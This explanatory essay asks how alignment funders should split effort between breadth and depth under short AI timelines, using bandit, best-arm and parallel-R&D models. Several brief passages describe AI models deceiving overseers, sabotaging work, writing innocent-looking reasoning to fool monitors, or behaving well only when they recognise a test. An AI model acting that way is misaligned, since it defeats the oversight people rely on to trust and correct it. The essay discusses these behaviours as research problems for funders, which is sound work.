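# Breadth or depth in alignment research when AI timelines are short

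## What the choice between breadth and depth is

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep those systems from doing great harm by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. Researchers disagree about which approach will work, so funders and researchers have to decide how many to back at once. Breadth means spreading the available effort over many approaches, and depth means concentrating it on a few. The decision is harder if transformative AI, meaning AI that could remake the economy and science, may arrive within a few years, because much of the research will be of little use if it comes afterwards.

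A funder with $100 million and perhaps three years in which results could still matter could make a hundred grants of $1 million or four of $25 million. Each small grant would pay for two or three people and their computing, while each large one could support a laboratory of about thirty people for the whole period. The small grants would almost certainly fund many ideas that fail, and perhaps one good idea that no committee would have ranked highly. The large grants depend on the funder's present judgement, but they would pay for experiments that a team of three could never run.

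The money could go to very different kinds of work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts some 800 links by research agenda. Five of the agendas give an idea of the range:

- Reverse engineering: take a trained network apart, work out what each component computes, and use the resulting circuit diagram to predict how the model will behave in new situations.
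- Chain-of-thought monitoring: read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and look for signs of deception.
- Control: assume that the model is already working against its developers, and design procedures that get useful work out of it anyway while blocking sabotage.
- Unlearning: remove dangerous knowledge, such as virology or hacking skills, from a finished model without training it again from scratch.
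- Satisficing: build systems that aim for "good enough" instead of the maximum, so that a small error in the stated goal does less damage.

A direction is a line of research with its own central idea and its own way of failing. A portfolio is the set of directions that a funder or field supports, and the share of support that each receives.

### Four properties of a portfolio

People who argue over whether a portfolio should be broad or deep are often arguing about different properties of it. The simplest is the number of research directions it funds, which is easy to confuse with the number of grants. A hundred grants for better chain-of-thought monitors all fund one direction, so four grants to laboratories doing unrelated work make a broader portfolio by this measure.

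With a fixed budget, the number of directions determines the average amount each receives, but not how the money is divided among them. If a funder spreads $100 million over 41 directions, the average is about $2.4 million. But the funder could give $60 million to one direction and $1 million to each of the other forty. That portfolio is broad by number of directions, but most of its money funds one of them in depth.

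Another question is whether the directions would fail together. Failures are correlated when several directions share an assumption that may turn out to be false. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, works only as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and Arb Research notes that training pressure can break that link. A funder might back a monitor that reads the reasoning, an auditing tool that searches old transcripts of it, and a training method that rewards models for reasoning honestly. These projects look separate, but all three would fail if models had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

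Research directions can also hedge one another. The most common alignment work at the large companies is iterative alignment, which adjusts a model by optimising its outputs. Arb Research lists among its assumptions that a model will find it hard to deceive its overseers without practice. Control instead assumes that the model is already trying to subvert the safety measures around it. A funder who supports one project of each kind is better protected against being wrong about deception than a funder who supports ten versions of either.

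The words "broad" and "deep" are most misleading about the remaining property, how soon a direction produces results. A deep investment, such as a $25 million control project, could plausibly have its first monitoring procedure running on a company's coding agents within months, because those agents already exist. A lone theorist working on satisficing, at a tiny fraction of the cost, might need ten years. Newness is also a poor guide to speed. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly, which they call emergent misalignment, and Arb Research says the agenda that grew from this finding "quickly led to a stream of exciting work".

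The choice between breadth and depth is also separate from how speculative the research is. Reverse engineering neural networks is speculative because its large payoff depends on whether they can be broken down into parts that people can understand. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, nevertheless invests in it deeply, with a whole interpretability team under Chris Olah. By contrast, a $200,000 grant for one more classifier to screen a model's inputs for known attacks would be a shallow but safe investment, since it would probably produce something usable.

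### How much time there may be

In alignment research, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People tend to quote a single year from this distribution, but the most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which half the probability has fallen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers, and many readers took its title for a prediction of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, because such distributions have a long tail of late arrivals.

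Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave an example of such a tail in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). He was forecasting the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these from his model's figures of 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too confident to him. On his numbers, a funder who planned only for the next three years would have covered a little over half of the probability. Timelines are short when much of the probability lies in the next few years, even if a one-in-five chance remains for the years after 2035.

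Three months later the same group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even their most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

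They checked the result in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, since several rely on the same few measurements from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

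The forecast assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow the pace so that work on the risks can keep up. He has since proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Alignment funders would welcome the delay, but it would hardly change the kind of problem they face.

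The companies' own dates fall in the same region, with more spread:

- OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it hopes for a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His earlier estimate was longer.
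- For the full automation of AI research and development, Arb Research recorded mid-2027 as the date given by Anthropic's leadership and 2028 to 2035 as the range from Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's company xAI spoke of superintelligence by 2030, and Meta had given no date.

These dates refer to different events, and they come from people who are raising money and hiring, which could bias them toward early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. If OpenAI's automated researcher also took one to three times as long as forecast, counting from December 2026, it would arrive between March 2028 and autumn 2030. But Todd's rule comes from forecasts of much nearer events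 and may not carry over.

Nearly everyone else in Todd's comparison expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

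Some forecasts overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the forecasts Todd could score were about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The record of underestimating test scores is some reason to shift probability towards earlier dates, but how far to shift it is unclear, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of transformative AI itself.

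For a funder, the speed at which forecasts change may be the more useful lesson. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. Many revisions of that size will occur during a three-year grant. The funder needs to estimate the horizon, the time left before results no longer help, which need not end when transformative AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues think that using a misaligned AI researcher to build its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, work on how to align that first researcher has to be finished before it starts building successors, however long the rest of the economy takes to change.

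### Two intuitions about a deadline

Many people's first reaction to a horizon of about three years is that it leaves no time to explore. Exploration is effort spent on learning which option is best, and exploitation is effort spent on the option that now looks best. Exploration helps later, when the funder uses what it learned. If the funder spends the first year on a hundred small trials, a ten-year horizon leaves nine years to use the winner, a three-year horizon leaves two, and an eighteen-month horizon leaves six months. On this view, the shorter the horizon, the more the funder should put into whatever looks best today.

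Others conclude from the same short timelines that there is no time to try research directions one after another. With thirty years, a field could put everything behind one direction, learn after five that it fails, and move to the next, for six attempts in all. With three years, it may not complete even one, so any second attempt has to run alongside the first. Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that timelines might be too short for the existing teams to get through the work in sequence, so the field should run more agendas at once and choose them so that they fail for different reasons. He also saw a practical obstacle. The plan needs a hundred leaders instead of four, and people who can lead an agenda are scarce, though engineers are fairly easy to hire or train.

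Both arguments are arithmetically correct, but they use different measures of success. Let *v*₁, *v*₂, … stand for what each direction has achieved by the deadline. The first intuition applies when achievements add up, so the funder wants to maximize *v*₁ + *v*₂ + …. For example, one team's filter removes some dangerous knowledge and another team's monitor catches some sabotage. Each month spent on a weaker direction then lowers the total by the difference between what it achieves there and what it would have achieved in the best direction. The second intuition applies when one adequate solution is enough and near misses count for little. The funder then wants to maximize the largest *v*, and ninety-nine failed grants do no harm if the hundredth succeeds.

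Each view also depends on other assumptions. Concentrating on the direction that looks best today makes sense only if the current ranking of directions is reliable. Pursuing many directions at once helps only if somebody can recognise which one works best, and if what worked for a team of three can be developed into something a company would use in the time left.

The value of a monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts depends on the definition of success. The monitor halves the harm if harm is proportional to the number of attempts that get through, but it barely reduces the risk if one successful attempt is enough for a catastrophe and the model can keep trying.

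## Models of exploring with few trials left

The standard mathematical model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull of an arm may earn something, and it reveals a little about that machine but nothing about the others. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* that clinical trials have motivated work on the problem from the start, because each patient gets one treatment and the doctor learns only how that treatment worked. In research, an arm stands for a direction and a pull for one period of work on it.

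Suppose an established direction is known to produce a useful result in 60% of periods, while the success rate of an untried direction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A researcher can work on one direction per period and wants as many useful results as possible before the deadline. After *s* successes in *n* trials of the untried direction, the best estimate of its success rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate therefore starts at 1/2, and the first trial moves it to 2/3 if it succeeds or 1/3 if it fails.

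With three periods left, staying with the established direction yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.800 expected successes. Starting with the untried one yields 0.5 in the first period, and what follows depends on the result:

- After a failure, the estimate is 1/3. The researcher goes back to the established direction and expects 1.2 from the remaining two periods.
- After a success, the estimate is 2/3, so the researcher tries the new direction again. Another success raises the estimate to 3/4 for the last period, while a failure lowers it to 1/2 and sends the researcher back to the established direction. The two periods together yield 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.

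With three periods left, starting with the untried direction yields 0.5 + (½ × 1.2) + (½ × 1.367) = 1.783, slightly less than the established direction's 1.800. With four periods left, the established direction yields 2.400. Starting with the untried direction yields 0.5 + (½ × 1.8) + (½ × 2.067) = 2.433, because the three remaining periods are worth 1.8 after an initial failure and 2.067 after an initial success. Exploring first therefore starts to yield more when four periods are left.

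Whether three or four periods are left, trying the new direction loses 0.1 expected successes in that period, because it succeeds half the time instead of 60%. The information from the trial adds 0.083 expected successes when three periods are left, which is too little to make up the loss, and 0.133 when four are left, which is enough. Even complete knowledge of the new direction's success rate would add only 0.08 per period, because the new direction is probably worse than the established one. If the established direction succeeded 70% of the time, a trial would lose 0.2 and complete knowledge would add 0.045 per period, so a trial could not make up its loss with five or fewer periods left.

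The horizon in this model is measured in trials, which a funder can easily confuse with years. If each trial takes a year, a three-year deadline leaves three trials, just short of the threshold in the 60% example. If each trial takes four months, the same deadline leaves nine, and exploring is clearly better. Near the threshold, making the wrong choice in either direction lowers the expected total by only about 1%.

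### A constant chance that time runs out

Funders do not know how many periods they have. Suppose that after each period there is a constant chance *h* that time runs out. Work done *t* periods from now then counts with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ. If successive periods yield results *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, …, the expected total is *r*₀ + (1 − *h*)*r*₁ + (1 − *h*)²*r*₂ + … An economist would write the same sum for income discounted over time, with 1 − *h* as the discount factor. The encyclopedia article *Gittins index* defines the factor as the probability that the process does not terminate. The average number of periods left, counting the present one, is 1/*h*. *Lecture 5* (Goodman, 2009) gives the matching rule of thumb that a person planning for *T* periods should use a discount factor of about 1 − 1/*T*.

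This discounted version of the problem has an exact solution, which is to always work on the direction with the highest Gittins index. An uncertain direction's index is the success rate that a fully known direction would need to be equally attractive, given that the researcher can try the uncertain one and switch to the known one at any time. Each index depends on only one direction, which greatly reduces the calculation. With eight directions that can each be in ten states of knowledge, a planner has to consider 80 separate states instead of 100 million combinations.

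*Gittens Index* (2019) reprints part of Gittins's 1979 table of the index for a discount factor of 0.75, which corresponds to a 25% chance per period that time runs out. The untried direction in the example has an index of 0.6211, just above the established direction's known 0.6, so the researcher should try it. A success raises its index to 0.7465, but after a failure it drops to 0.4256 and the researcher should go back to the established direction. If the chance of running out of time is one in three, the untried direction's index starts just below 0.6, so the researcher should not explore. The average horizons in these two cases are four and three periods, so the boundary lies between three and four, as it did with a fixed deadline.

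A longer horizon can justify exploring even a direction that looks poor. Goodman describes one arm with a known success rate of 50% and many others with an expected rate of one in three. At a discount factor of 0.999, or about a thousand periods, the best strategy spends some time on the others, because at least one of them is almost certainly much better than 50%. At 0.75, each of those arms has the same index as above, 0.4256, so the gambler should play only the arm with the known rate.

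Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved a related result for patient planners whose beliefs follow a bell curve. Their index is close to the quantile of the belief that matches the discount factor, so at a discount factor of 0.99 they should judge a direction by the rate they think it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. Impatient planners should use a rate below the matching quantile. At a discount factor of 0.75, that quantile of the uniform belief in the example would be 0.75, while the true index is 0.6211.

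Real forecasts do not give a constant yearly chance of automation. Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder implies about 24% a year up to 2030 and about 13% a year afterwards. Lifland and colleagues' newer estimate for white-collar automation implies roughly 33% to 60% a year. If research stopped helping once white-collar work was automated, a year-long trial in the 60% example would at best roughly break even. The Gittins rule is not exactly optimal when the chance varies or the end date is fixed, although Cowan and Katehakis (2014) extended it to discount factors that change over time. With few periods, it is easier to calculate every branch, as in the three-period example.

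### When only the final choice counts

An AI company can keep using its present monitoring system while a separate team tests another, so it does not have to give up useful results to explore, as the researcher in a bandit problem does. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models a decision-maker who can study one project while using a different one, and who does not see the payoffs along the way. In the 60% example, this separation makes exploration worthwhile with only two periods left. The company uses the established direction in the first period and switches if the test of the new one succeeds, which yields 0.6 + (½ × 2/3) + (½ × 0.6) = 1.233 instead of 1.200. The company has to pay for the second team but loses no output.

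A Gittins-style index does not give the best plan in Lizzeri and colleagues' model, because the value of studying one project depends on the state of the other. Information is worth having only if it could change which project the decision-maker uses, so the less promising project can be the better one to study. If a company is already 95% sure of its main method, another favourable result won't change its choice, but a surprisingly good result from the alternative might.

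Best-arm identification goes further and counts only the option chosen at the end. The researcher has a fixed number of trials and tries to pick the direction with the highest success rate. This model suits research meant to decide what a company should build into its next system. In the 60% example, the researcher learns nothing from more work on the established direction, so the expected success rate of the final choice stays at 0.6. One trial of the untried direction raises it to 0.633, two trials raise it to 0.65, and complete knowledge would raise it to 0.68. Exploration therefore no longer needs at least four periods to be worthwhile, and even a single trial is worth making however close the deadline is.

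Most real trials do cost something. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index with a problem called Pandora's box, in which a searcher pays to open boxes but can keep only one prize. Suppose the searcher already has a prize worth 10 and can open two boxes, each at a cost of 1. The safer box has a 50% chance of containing a prize worth 14, and the riskier box has a 20% chance of containing one worth 18. Each is otherwise empty. The safer box has an index of 12 and the riskier box has an index of 13, so the optimal searcher opens the riskier box first and opens the safer one only if the first is empty. After opening costs, this is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

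If there is time to open only one box, the safer one becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 11.0 against 10.6 for the long shot. The long shot went first only because the searcher could fall back on the safer box afterwards, and the deadline removes that possibility. If the searcher can open both boxes at the same time, the expected value is 11.2. A deadline can therefore make it worthwhile to pay for both at once, even though the money spent on the safer box is wasted whenever the long shot succeeds.

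### How many directions to test at once

Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, studied how many options to divide a fixed number of trials among when all the trials must be assigned before any results arrive. Each option has its own hidden success rate. After seeing all the successes and failures together, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated rate.

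If the rates are uniform between 0 and 1, and *M* options receive *L* trials each, the expected success rate of the final choice is

1 − [1*ᴹ* + 2*ᴹ* + … + (*L* + 1)*ᴹ*] / [(*L* + 1)*ᴹ*(*L* + 2)].

The table shows the values that this formula gives for one trial per option and for the best even division.

| Total trials | One trial each | Best even division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.646 | 4 options, 1 trial each: 0.646 |
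| 10 | 0.666 | 5 options, 2 trials each: 0.716 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 10 options, 10 trials each: 0.869 |

Pure breadth stops improving because one success is weak evidence, raising the estimate for an option to only 2/3. Trying a hundred options once each would leave about fifty tied at that level, and the decision-maker would have to pick among them at random. At the other extreme, putting fifty trials into each of two options yields 0.663, because precise estimates are of little use if neither option is good.

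With even division and uniform rates, giving each option one trial is best for totals of up to five trials. Above that, the best number of options soon falls well below the number of trials. Seven is an exception, because seven trials can be divided evenly only among seven options or one. For large totals, the best number of options grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials, so with a hundred times as many trials, it is only about ten times as large.

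Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that the threshold fell to three trials when most options were good and rose to about ten when good ones were rare. In the rare case, the best number of options also grew faster, with an exponent of 0.64 instead of about 0.5. As good options become extremely rare, the threshold rises without limit. People who think that almost every alignment direction will fail therefore have a reason within this model to spread their trials widely.

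The result also depends on what counts as one trial. If an informative trial costs $1 million, a funder with $100 million can run a hundred and should test about ten directions, with ten trials each. If an informative trial costs $25 million, the same funder can run only four and should test four directions once each. A deadline that cut the number of trials from a hundred to four would likewise reduce both the number of directions and the number of trials of each.

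Moreno-Bote and colleagues assume all the options look equally good at the start. A funder with reliable reasons to prefer some of them should test fewer. The model also treats each option as a single thing to accept or reject, but a research direction opens up further choices as people work on it. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* models these choices as a tree in which every branch leads to more branches. When good branches were common, the best plan followed two at each level and went as deep as possible, whatever the number of trials. Following one or three did much worse. A funder who expects most of the value to come from later discoveries within a direction should therefore choose more depth than the square-root rule gives.

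In this model, seeing results along the way adds fairly little to the expected reward. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also let the decision-maker test in successive waves and keep only the options that had done best so far. The best plans began with more options and then narrowed them down, but fixing the whole plan in advance by the square-root rule reduced the expected reward by less than 9% at every number of trials. If the rest of the model is realistic, a deadline that rules out intermediate decisions does limited harm, as long as it leaves enough trials.

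### Dropping half the directions at a time

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a simple method for using such intermediate results, called sequential halving. It divides the trials about equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each one. With 64 trials, the square-root rule would give eight directions eight trials each. Sequential halving can start with the same eight directions and needs three rounds to reduce them to one, so each round has a budget of about 21 trials:

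1. All eight directions get two trials each, 16 in total, and the best four continue.
2. Those four get five trials each, 20 in total, and the best two continue.
3. The last two get ten trials each, another 20, and the better one wins.

Rounding leaves eight trials unused. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024) gives such leftovers to the two finalists. Each finalist then gets 21 trials in total, compared with eight under equal division. The method gathers the most evidence on the two directions that look best, which are the hardest to choose between.

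The method makes its first cuts on very little evidence. A direction that succeeds 70% of the time will fail both of its first two trials in 9% of cases, and the method will then probably drop it. Even so, Karnin and colleagues proved that the number of trials the method needs is close to the minimum for any method, with a gap that grows extremely slowly as the problem gets larger. Koyamada and colleagues cite a bound under which the expected shortfall from the best option is at most about √(*n*/*T*) for *n* options and *T* trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many trials would halve this bound.

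Sequential halving also limits breadth. Every option needs at least one trial in the first round, so the total must be at least *n* times the number of rounds. Eight directions need three rounds and 24 trials, while a hundred need seven rounds and 700 trials. A funder with only 64 trials can start with at most sixteen directions. A funder who spends the whole budget on a hundred grants, testing each idea once, has no money left for the comparisons that would identify the best one.

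The method needs little calendar time because all the trials within a round can run at once. Eight directions need only three sets of results, or one a year for three years. In practice, results may arrive in batches that straddle two rounds. Koyamada and colleagues proved that their version of the method makes the same choice as the original if there are enough batches. For eight directions and batches of eight or more trials, twelve batches are enough. The deadline matters here because it limits how many times a funder can look at results and move money.

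### How well alignment research fits

Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem for the Gittins index "rather fragile". Chakravorty and Mahajan list what it requires: the player works on one option at a time, the other options do not change, and the reward depends only on the option in use. Alignment researchers work on many directions at once, and a direction changes when its funding ends, because its staff find other jobs. The exact index is therefore a poor guide to dividing a field's money. The comparison behind it is still useful, and Scully and Terenin describe problems where choosing by the index works well even though it is no longer optimal.

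All of these models require feedback that researchers can interpret. Suppose the researcher in the 60% example misreads each result of the untried direction with probability *q*, taking a success for a failure or the reverse. After one apparent success, the direction's estimated success rate is 2/3 − *q*/3, which is above 0.6 only if *q* is less than 0.2. If the researcher misreads more than one result in five, a single trial cannot change the decision, so it has no value even if it takes no time or resources.

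More trials can fix the problem if the errors are random. When one result in five is wrong, two apparent successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.68, which is enough to justify switching. Noisy feedback is therefore a reason to test fewer directions more thoroughly, though a funder need not test them all equally. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts sequential halving to cases where some options give noisier results than others.

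Systematic errors are much worse. If a training method teaches models to behave well only when they recognise a test, it will look good in every trial, and sequential halving will give it more money in each round. Extra trials of the same kind only make the funder more confident in the wrong answer. If alignment feedback is often misleading in this way, as some evidence suggests, neither the square-root rule nor sequential halving can justify a particular allocation. Information is still useful only if it can change a decision, which is a reason to spend on better tests before more trials.

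Findings can also go out of date before the deadline because the options change. For example, a monitoring method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. If each year there is a 25% chance that time runs out and an independent 25% chance that new models make a finding obsolete, a finding from this year has only a 56% chance of still being useful next year. This makes early exploration less valuable, as a shorter deadline does, because there is less time to use what it finds. Sequential halving also never retests the directions it drops, so a direction that failed on weak models is not tried again on strong ones.

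New directions also appear while researchers are testing the old ones. *Searching for “Arms”* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2023) adds the search for new options to the bandit problem and shows that an index rule remains optimal, with search having its own index. If searching is at least as productive as before, a decision-maker who goes back to it never returns to the options already found. If it is becoming less productive, the old options are worth keeping in reserve. There is therefore still a case for some exploration when new options can be added, but part of that exploration should go to finding directions not yet on the list.

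Of the model's assumptions, alignment research probably violates independence between arms most clearly. The figure of 0.869 for ten options with ten trials each depends on their rates being unrelated. If all ten had the same rate, choosing between them would gain nothing, and the expected rate would be 0.5. Several projects that all rely on honest written reasoning come close to this case. The square-root rule can still be useful if the funder counts each group of directions that would fail together as one option.

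Exploration also takes fewer trials when projects share an assumption, since a test of one project is evidence about the others. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) proposes an algorithm for options that fall into blocks, which eliminates whole blocks before choosing the best option within the last one. A funder could similarly start by testing whether models' written reasoning is honest at all. If it is not, that one experiment rules out every project that assumes it is, and the funder can use the remaining trials on other projects.

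## Models of parallel research when one success is enough

A funder who needs only one adequate result by a deadline can ask how likely at least one direction is to work in time. Economists studied this question in the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide whether paying for rival designs of the same weapon was a waste. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for RAND's study of Air Force research, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

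*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from 1961. An air force wants one new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another 50 months and $100 million.

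With a single prototype, the expected total cost is therefore 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million. If the air force builds two at once, the chance that both are poor is 36%, and the expected total is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the air force is less likely to have to finish a poor design.

Scherer points out that the example leaves out a cheaper plan. The air force could build prototypes one at a time, dropping the first or second if it is poor and finishing the third regardless of its test results. The table compares the plans and adds each plan's chance of finishing within 40 months.

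| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of finishing in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 40% |

The sequence is the cheapest plan on average, but with a 40-month deadline it is no more likely to succeed than a single prototype, because the second attempt would start in month 20 and finish in month 60 at the earliest. With a 60-month deadline, the sequence would have a 64% chance of success, the same as two simultaneous prototypes have by month 40.

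The best number of prototypes depends on the value of finishing on time. Suppose the air force gives up if none of the designs is good, since a poor one would arrive too late. The second prototype then adds $22 million to the expected cost and 24 percentage points to the chance of success, or $92 million per additional success. The third costs $119 million per additional success, the fourth $166 million and the eighth $943 million. An aircraft worth $200 million would justify four prototypes, and one worth $1 billion would justify eight. The justified number rises slowly with the aircraft's value because each further prototype helps only if all the others are poor.

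### How many projects to start, and when

If there is time for several rounds, a funder should start with few projects and add more in later rounds. In a calculation Scherer first published in 1966, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops as soon as one succeeds. The later rounds can be large because the funder probably won't have to pay for them.

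This plan could require 60 projects, but on average it requires about 23. Starting ten in every period would require about 24, so the exact pattern matters little. Starting all 60 at once would always require all 60. Even one decision point lowers the average considerably. Starting 21 projects, and then the other 39 if none succeeds, would require about 34 on average.

Sequential halving does the opposite, starting with many directions and ending with few. The difference comes from what the funder learns. In Scherer's calculation, each project visibly succeeds or fails, and its failure gives the funder no information about the others. Sequential halving is for cases where every direction produces mixed results and the funder has to work out which is best. A search for a proof fits Scherer's assumptions fairly well, while a comparison of monitoring methods is closer to the case sequential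 halving is meant for.

A deadline also changes the number of projects worth paying for. Scherer considers trials that take a year, cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. He spreads the trials evenly over the years and discounts future money at 6% a year. The most profitable plans are:

- One round: 108 trials, with a 66% chance of success.
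- Two rounds: 87 trials a year and up to 174 in all, with an 83% chance.
- Four rounds: 66 trials a year and up to 264 in all, with a 93% chance.

A funder whose deadline allows only one round should therefore run more trials at once than a funder with time for four rounds, but fewer in total. Profits rose substantially between one round and two, and only a little after that, so leaving time for a second round is especially valuable. But these figures assume that benefits continue for decades. If the deadline also cut the benefits short, fewer trials would be worth their cost.

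These calculations all leave out what researchers learn from a failure. If two directions each have a 30% chance of success, trying both at once gives a 51% chance of at least one success. If learning from the first failure would raise the second direction's chance to 45%, trying them in sequence would give 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.45) = 61.5%. Scherer found that this kind of learning strengthens the case for working in sequence, while learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for parallel work. Teams that share partial results may get some of the benefit of a sequence without waiting for each other to finish.

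### Which direction to try first

The directions so far have been equally promising. When they differ, the standard rule comes from Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, which introduced the Pandora's box problem. The rule gives each project a reservation price, which plays the same role as the Gittins index. It is the value *z* of a result already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping there and trying the project:

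*z* = −*c* + *β* × E[max(*x*, *z*)]

Here *c* is the project's cost, *x* its uncertain payoff, and *β* the discount factor for the time the project takes. The searcher tries projects in descending order of price and stops when the best result so far is worth more than the price of every untried project.

Weitzman's example is a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, and omega alone has an expected value of 19.7.

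The company should still develop omega first, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. As with the two boxes described earlier, the riskier option goes first because the safer one is still available if the long shot fails, and only a high result can end the search early.

The advantage of a long shot depends on its having a larger payoff. If every success is worth the same amount *R*, and time does not matter, a project's reservation price reduces to *R* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is its cost and *p* is its chance of success. The searcher should then start with the project that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. A funder who needs only an adequate solution has no reason to prefer an unlikely direction just because its best outcome would be unusually good.

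A project's reservation price also falls as its duration rises, because a longer project delays both its own payoff and the use of whatever the searcher already has. In *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) calculate that without interest, alpha's price is 70 and omega's is 140. With 10% interest, the prices are 55.8 and 58.0, so omega's lead almost disappears. If omega took three periods instead of two, its price would drop to 40.3 and the searcher would try alpha first.

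Weitzman notes that 1 − *β* can also stand for the chance that the search ends in a catastrophe that wipes out all the rewards. If that chance were 25% in each period, alpha's price would be 43.1 and omega's 12.7. The company would develop alpha first and then stop, because even alpha's worse result, 55, is higher than omega's price. Omega, which should go first at a 10% interest rate, would then not be worth trying.

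The rule assumes that the searcher works on one project at a time and faces no binding deadline, and Weitzman lists both among the model's limitations. In his own example, the company would do better to overlap the projects, starting omega immediately and alpha one period later so that both finish after two periods. This plan is worth 57.3, more than either sequence. A two-period deadline would rule out developing one after the other but would not affect the overlapping plan. With a one-period deadline, the company could develop only alpha.

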